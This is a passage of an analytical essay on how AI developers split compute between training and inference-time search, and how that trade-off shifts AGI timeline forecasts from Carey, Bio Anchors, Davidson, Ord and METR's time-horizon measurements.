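| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $4.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 69% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | – | – | about half |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The two largest developers are close to equal spending, while Z.ai is far from it. One possible reason is growth, because a developer trains this year's models partly for next year's users. If inference triples every year, training that matches next year's inference will take 75% of this year's compute. OpenAI's computing capacity, measured by its power use, roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025. A small company that hopes to gain many more users would have an even higher R&D share.

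The inference figures are uncertain. For Anthropic, Epoch AI took a projected revenue of $4.5 billion and a reported gross margin of 40%, and counted the remaining 60% of revenue as inference compute. For OpenAI, the figures probably leave out the compute Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that compute at up to about a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Including all of it would raise inference from half of the 2025 total to about 60%.

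R&D compute also covers much more than the T in the cost model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found that at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, most of this compute went to experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 therefore cost less than $2 billion, and possibly much less, compared with $1.8 billion for inference. The developer pays for experiments once, but their results can benefit several later models, so their cost can't be cleanly assigned to any one model.

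Some R&D compute is also used for search. A model that writes artificial training data or practises on problems with checkable answers is running inference, just as AlphaGo Zero was during its training games. The companies' researchers also use models in their own work, and Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. The published split between R&D and inference separates work for the company from work for its customers, so it gives little information about how much of either is search.

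For 2026, more is known about how much AI companies spend on compute than about how they divide it. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and Epoch AI estimates that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. But Strauss and O'Reilly note that Anthropic's stock market filing omits how many tokens its models processed, what each token cost and how much of its contracted capacity was in use. Without those figures, outsiders can't estimate n or s for the company's models, or check whether its spending is near the cheapest division.

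## What does the split imply for forecasts of the compute advanced AI needs?

Many forecasts of advanced AI estimate how much compute it would take to train the system and when developers will be able to afford it. If search can replace some of the training, developers can reach a given ability earlier, but it costs more to use. Most well-known forecasts leave out this tradeoff.

### What earlier forecasts assumed

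Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, started from OpenAI's finding that the compute in the largest AI experiments was growing about tenfold a year. Carey asked when that trend would pass three milestones. The first was the compute needed to simulate a human brain for an 18-year childhood, and the last was the compute needed to simulate the evolution of nervous systems. Between them came a milestone based on Go. AlphaGo Zero overtook the program that beat Lee Sedol after about 2.5 million games against itself, which would take a person 285 years at an hour per game. The median estimate for simulating a brain was 10^18 operations a second, so the Go milestone is

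285 years × 3.2 × 10^7 seconds × 10^18 ≈ 9 × 10^27 FLOP.

Carey's calculation depends on search, although it has no separate term for it. AlphaGo Zero overtook the earlier program only by searching. The milestone uses only the number of training games from AlphaGo Zero. It replaces the search in each game with an hour of simulated thought, which takes over half a million times more compute.

Carey thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as people, could come before or after this milestone. General ability should take more examples than Go does. But AGI could start from existing knowledge, as the original AlphaGo did when it learned from about a tenth as many games.

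Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, known as Bio Anchors, also bases estimates on a human lifetime and on the whole of evolution. It gives most weight to estimates of the compute needed to train a network that takes about as much compute to run as a brain does. These estimates rise by about five orders of magnitude if the network has to think or act for a month, rather than ten seconds, for each piece of training data.

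Bio Anchors ties the compute needed to run a system to the brain's, so it considers only one way of dividing the work between training and search. It does not consider a system with a hundredth of the training that searches a thousand times longer.

Cotra doubted the lifetime estimate partly because it implied that developers could well have trained transformative AI with less than 10^23 FLOP, the size of the largest training run of 2019. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* replies that the brain may learn by a fundamentally different kind of algorithm. If so, the failure of existing networks at that scale is weak evidence of how much compute a brain-like algorithm would need.

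The "cumulative optimization power" model of 2022 leaves out the compute used to run a trained system. It ranks brains and artificial networks by P = C × T, where C is the number of operations per cycle and T is the number of training cycles. A honeybee gets 10^17, the original AlphaGo 5 × 10^20, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 3 × 10^23 and a 30-year-old human 10^25. The model combined this ranking with the trend in hardware to forecast a 75% chance of AGI by 2032.

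In that ranking, the model attributes AlphaGo's professional-level Go to its training compute, but the version that beat a professional also used 176 GPUs for search. The human figure does include search, because it counts everything a brain does in 30 years, both learning and working out what to do about particular problems. Developers have since trained language models with about 10^25 FLOP. This doesn't refute the model, which only treats 10^25 FLOP as the region where AGI becomes possible.

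### Davidson's explicit trade

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) directly includes the trade-off between training compute and runtime compute. Its best guess is that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10^36 FLOP and running one copy would take 10^16 FLOP per second. Better algorithms count as extra compute, so one FLOP used with 2025 algorithms might be equivalent to ten used with 2020 algorithms.

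These two figures imply that a developer with enough compute to train the system would have far more than it needs to run it. If training lasts 10^7 seconds, or about four months, it requires chips that perform 10^29 operations a second. The same chips could then run 10^13 (10 trillion) copies of the system. No developer needs that many at first, so it could stop training much earlier and use the surplus to let a weaker system think longer.

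In one of Davidson's examples, a training run is 10 times too small, and 100 times as much thinking makes up for it. In another, the run is 100 times too small, and the developer uses enough compute to run 100 billion full AGIs but gets the output of one billion. Some of the evidence for this trade-off came from OpenAI, which found that generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger.

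Davidson estimated that search could cut the compute needed for training by one to three orders of magnitude, possibly more, and bring full automation forward by about five years. The five-year figure fits the report's other assumptions. Once the largest runs use a large share of the world's AI chips, Davidson expects effective compute to grow by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year without help from AI, so two orders of magnitude take five years.

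### A forecast from start to finish

Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that AGI takes 10^31 FLOP to train with today's methods and that the largest training run so far used 10^27. Training AGI would then take 10,000 times as much compute as that run.

Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the compute used to pre-train language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. Ord adds that growth seems to have slowed since. If compute grows four- to fivefold a year, it takes 5.7 to 6.6 years to increase by four orders of magnitude.

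Next, subtract what search can replace. The years saved are

log₁₀(training replaced) / log₁₀(growth per year).

In the Go conversion, 10,000 simulations a move replaced about 2,500 times more training, or 3.4 orders of magnitude. If training compute grows fivefold a year, an increase that large takes 3.4 / 0.70 ≈ 4.9 years. If it grows fourfold, the increase takes 3.4 / 0.60 ≈ 5.6 years. The best guess of 40,000 simulations, which replaces about 8,200 times more training, gives 5.6 to 6.5 years. A forecaster who took the Go figures at face value would therefore expect AGI about five to six years earlier, which in this example is within about a year.

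The total cost also includes running the system. If a copy of the fully trained system uses Davidson's 10^16 FLOP a second, and a chip performing 10^15 operations a second rents for $2 an hour, the copy needs ten chips and costs $20 an hour to run. The system that relies on search needs 10,000 times as much compute, which costs $200,000 an hour.

Finally, the split affects how many copies of the system the training chips can run afterwards. If both training runs last 10^7 seconds, the full run's chips perform 10^24 operations a second and can run 100 million copies. The smaller run uses 4 × 10^27 FLOP, so its chips perform 4 × 10^20 operations a second. Each copy now needs 10^20 operations a second, so these chips can run only four. With 40,000 simulations, the chips couldn't run even one copy at full speed.

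The language-model version of the calculation is less dramatic. As a rule of thumb, Ord counts an order of magnitude of inference as worth 0.7 of pre-training:

effective orders of magnitude = pre-training + 0.7 × inference.

By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times more inference would perform roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. Replacing a factor of 10 in training takes 10^(1/0.7), or about 27, times more inference, and replacing a factor of 100 takes about 720 times more. The table stops there because most techniques studied so far stop working after an order of magnitude or two.

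| Case | Training run (FLOP) | Years saved | Cost per copy-hour | Copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No extra search | 10^31 | – | $20 | 100 million |
| Language models, one order of magnitude | 10^30 | 1.4–1.7 | $540 | 370,000 |
| Language models, two orders of magnitude | 10^29 | 2.9–3.3 | $14,000 | 1,400 |
| Go rate, 10,000 simulations | 4 × 10^27 | 4.9–5.6 | $200,000 | 4 |

These exchange rates are already stated in compute, so they need no further correction for the smaller network that usually goes with a smaller training run. The prices would fall as hardware improves. A developer would also have chips besides those used in the largest run, but because spending on training and inference is roughly equal, the extra chips might only double the number of copies.

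Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates, with large error bars, that ten times more effective compute raises an AI system by about one standard deviation of human ability. On that estimate, search that replaced a 100-fold increase in training compute would lift a system from an average practitioner's level to about the 98th percentile.

### Early, expensive, and then perhaps cheap

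A developer who can run 1,400 copies at $14,000 an hour has AGI in the sense that the system can do the work. But few employers would pay that, and 1,400 workers are too few to change an economy. Ord points out that the first human-level systems might therefore cost more than the people they could replace. Researchers could study them, and governments could see demonstrations, before they had much effect on the world. Forecasts based on the first demonstration would then give different dates from those based on widespread use.

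The gap might not last long, because extra compute improves the system as well as adding copies, as in Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*. With ten times the compute, a developer can have a system that needs 1/27 as much search, and so can run about 270 times as many copies (10 × 27). At the growth rates used above, the number of copies rises 30- to 50-fold a year, so 1,400 copies become 370,000 in about a year and a half.

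A small number of copies could also matter if they worked on the right problem. A commenter on *A compute based framework for thinking about the future* accepts that inference costs would make it hard to automate the whole economy quickly, but expects developers to first use their copies to improve AI algorithms, which would make later systems better and cheaper. An AI researcher that costs $14,000 an hour is too expensive for most companies, but might be worth it to one that spends billions of dollars on compute.

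Whether search continues to need a lot of compute depends on when developers use it, which is the main distinction in Ord's essay. Inference at deployment repeats the search each time somebody uses the system. When developers run inference during training instead, they distil the results into the model, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero, and users get the improvement without repeating that search.

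The first kind of inference lowers the training compute a forecaster has to assume but raises the compute needed to run the system, while the second does the opposite. A forecaster therefore has to know which kind a training requirement already includes. More than 99% of AlphaGo Zero's training compute was search. If the 10^31 FLOP in the example also consisted mostly of search, subtracting the Go saving would partly double-count the benefit of search.

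The more a system relies on search, the fewer examples it can produce for distillation, so a very early demonstration might be the hardest kind to turn into a product that takes little compute to run. In the case that saves two orders of magnitude, 1,400 copies running for four months would do about 440 years of work at human speed. That is more than the 285 years of Go that Carey calculated, although a general system would have far more to learn than one game. In the Go case, four copies would do about 15 months of work in the same time.

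Ord is unsure whether repeated distillation will work for language models. The gains could level off quickly, each round might need a larger network, or the engineering could take years. If it does work, outsiders may not notice, because a developer can complete many rounds before releasing anything. A forecaster who watched only public models would then estimate too late a date for the ability.

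### Is Go a fair guide?

Go suits search unusually well because its rules determine the exact consequences of every move and who has won, and applying them takes almost no compute. A program can try 10,000 continuations in seconds. A program planning chemistry experiments can't run that many in a laboratory, and a simulation accurate enough to replace the laboratory might take a great deal of compute.

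The lack of exact rules may matter less than it seems, since replacing MuZero's learned predictions with a perfect simulator barely improved its scores. The compute needed to simulate a world is also a poor measure of how hard that world is to master, because problems with simple rules can be hard to solve. Cryptographers, for example, choose problems that take a few lines to state but that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time.

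The lack of a verifier is a more serious problem. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published tests that included tasks requiring judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A system that can't tell good evaluations from bad ones gains little by generating more of them.

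As a partial answer, Ord suggests that a developer could have a model write many essays, edit them over several rounds and keep those that score best for originality, insight and freedom from errors. This replaces a perfect verifier with a trained one. But models that score arguments less accurately than people do would be weak judges of such essays, and a long search would favor the essays they overrated.

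This affects forecasts of AGI more than forecasts of AI mathematics. AGI has to do nearly all cognitive tasks, so its date depends on the tasks where search helps least. If search replaces a factor of 2,500 in training compute for proving theorems but only a factor of three for choosing what to research, the developer still needs about a third of the full training run. The saving in Go is a reasonable upper limit for tasks with a fast, exact checker, but far too high for all the tasks AGI has to do.

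Search could still make AGI arrive sooner indirectly. Programming has fairly good checkers, so search could improve it early, and better programming speeds up AI research. Davidson found that if the requirement for AGI stays fixed, AGI arrives sooner when weaker systems can automate useful work with much less training. Early gains from search on checkable tasks are an example of this.

### An unknown requirement

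Nobody knows how much training compute AGI requires, and the uncertainty is much larger than any plausible saving from search. The brain estimates that Carey used range from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 operations a second, which puts the Go milestone between about 3 × 10^23 and 9 × 10^34 FLOP. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 10^36 to about 10^31 FLOP, the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2034. Davidson ranks the training requirement first among the factors that affect the speed of the transition, and the limit on trading training compute for runtime compute seventh.

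Measuring what AI can already do can narrow the range a little. *Takeoff speeds update*, a revision of Davidson's forecast, used research tests and surveys suggesting that AI could already automate roughly 1% to 10% of AI research tasks. In the original model, this level of automation required more compute, so the revision lowered the estimate of the compute needed for AGI.

Removing a factor of 100 saves about three years at the growth rates used here, whether the full requirement is 10^31 or 10^36. The size of the requirement does affect whether the search is practical. Suppose again that search replaces a factor of 100 in training and that a fully trained copy takes 10^16 FLOP a second to run.

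| Full training requirement (FLOP) | Copies without extra search | Copies with 720 times more search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^28 | 100,000 | 1 |
| 10^31 | 100 million | 1,400 |
| 10^36 | 10 trillion | 140 million |

Search therefore shortens a forecast most when AGI takes a lot of compute to train. Davidson's estimate that search saves five years depends on a training requirement so high that, by the time anyone comes close to meeting it, compute for running the system is abundant. If the requirement is only 10^28 FLOP, search only brings forward a demonstration of a single copy, unless a system with so little training also needs much less compute to run.

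### Better algorithms change both sides

The worked forecast assumes that only compute grows. In practice, better methods also reduce the training needed for a given ability, so search saves less time. If a developer would have reached the same ability within a year without search, search saves at most a year.

Estimates of how fast methods improve vary widely. Davidson assumed in 2023 that algorithms for training AGI would double in efficiency every 2.5 years, and called this conservative. Ord cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a GPT-4-level model falls about fourfold a year, but that includes the effect of cheaper hardware. The table uses two possible rates of improvement in methods and an assumed 4.5-fold annual growth in compute.

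| Yearly reduction in the training needed | Years saved by replacing a factor of 100 | Years saved at the Go rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| 3-fold | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 9-fold | 1.2 | 2.1 |

Going from 3-fold to 9-fold a year means methods improve twice as fast. Recent evidence makes a change on this scale worth considering. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

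The speed-up led Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, to move strongly towards shorter timelines, because AI was better at AI research, and improving faster, than he had realised. He was less sure that progress would keep accelerating. Research had roughly doubled in speed without running short of compute for experiments, but a shortage could come later. Some new algorithms may also emerge only at larger scales of training, in which case better researchers couldn't fully replace larger training runs.

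Better methods also affect the exchange rate and the compute needed to run a system. They can produce smaller networks of the same ability, so each step of a search takes less compute. Training a model to reason can also let it think for longer before the gains stop. Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 used about 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. The worked forecast's limit of one or two orders of magnitude applies to techniques researchers have already measured, so it could be too low for future ones.

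### Forecasting from measured ability

Some forecasters avoid estimating the training requirement by extrapolating what AI systems can do. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long tasks take human experts. METR predicts that a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours would succeed half the time on a task that takes an expert two hours, though the model may take much less time.

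METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures a task's length by the average time their successful attempts take. It gives each AI agent tools and six attempts at each task, with a limit on tokens and time. It then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measure in November. According to Newsroom America, the update added much longer tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. On METR's original plot, the length of task that the best models could complete had doubled every four months. In May 2026 METR had warned that its older tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so suppose that the best models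 had reached 16 hours by then. A working year is roughly 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long, which is about seven doublings. If the trend held from May onwards, models would reach it in

7 × 4 = 28 months,

or around September 2028.

Measurement errors matter less here than errors in a FLOP requirement. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to account for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but at one doubling every four months, that shifts the date by only about five months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger experts, a possibility that remains untested.

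The time horizon measures learning and search together. An agent that writes code, runs it, reads the errors and tries again is using inference compute to make up for its first mistakes. A longer horizon could come from a better-trained network, more thinking per task or both, and the published trend doesn't separate them. This makes it easier to predict when an ability will appear, because the forecaster doesn't have to work out how much inference compute can replace a given amount of training compute. The forecaster still needs the price of each task to predict how many people will be able to use the ability.

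METR's results for GPT-5 give some idea of what extra attempts could add. The model had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. In repeated attempts at tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With six attempts and a perfect checker, it would have solved about two-thirds of these tasks, compared with about half on a single attempt. Most of its failures were on tasks it couldn't do at all within the limits, where a few more tries would probably not have helped.

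METR also counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks, not as one long task, because a developer could divide them among many copies of a model. In a long task, such as debugging a complex system, later steps depend on what earlier steps revealed. Parallel search helps less with such tasks, so a developer can't get a longer horizon just by running thousands of copies.

Extrapolating recent progress also relies on a hidden assumption about compute. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, attributes part of the recent pace of progress to the rapid growth of reinforcement learning from a small share of compute. It forecast that this pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once that share became large. Some abilities were still improving exponentially in November, but the share cannot exceed 100%. Once it stops rising, the trend would depend on the same growth in chips and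 methods as the forecasts in FLOP.

Some models combine the two approaches. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its developers' previous model had, largely because it assumed AI would speed up research less before then. Less than a year later, METR found a roughly twofold speed-up. A forecast that uses measured abilities can therefore still be wrong if it misjudges how much those abilities speed up research.

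The choice of tasks is a larger source of error than the curve. METR's main tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, and search and reinforcement learning work best under those same conditions. In METR's own comparisons, AI systems succeeded less often on messier tasks, and much less often when people judged the whole result instead of running a test. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. At one doubling every four months, a factor of 100 takes a little over two years. An ability whose horizon is a hundredth of the headline figure would therefore reach a horizon of one working year around the end of 2030, but only if it improved equally fast without an automatic checker.
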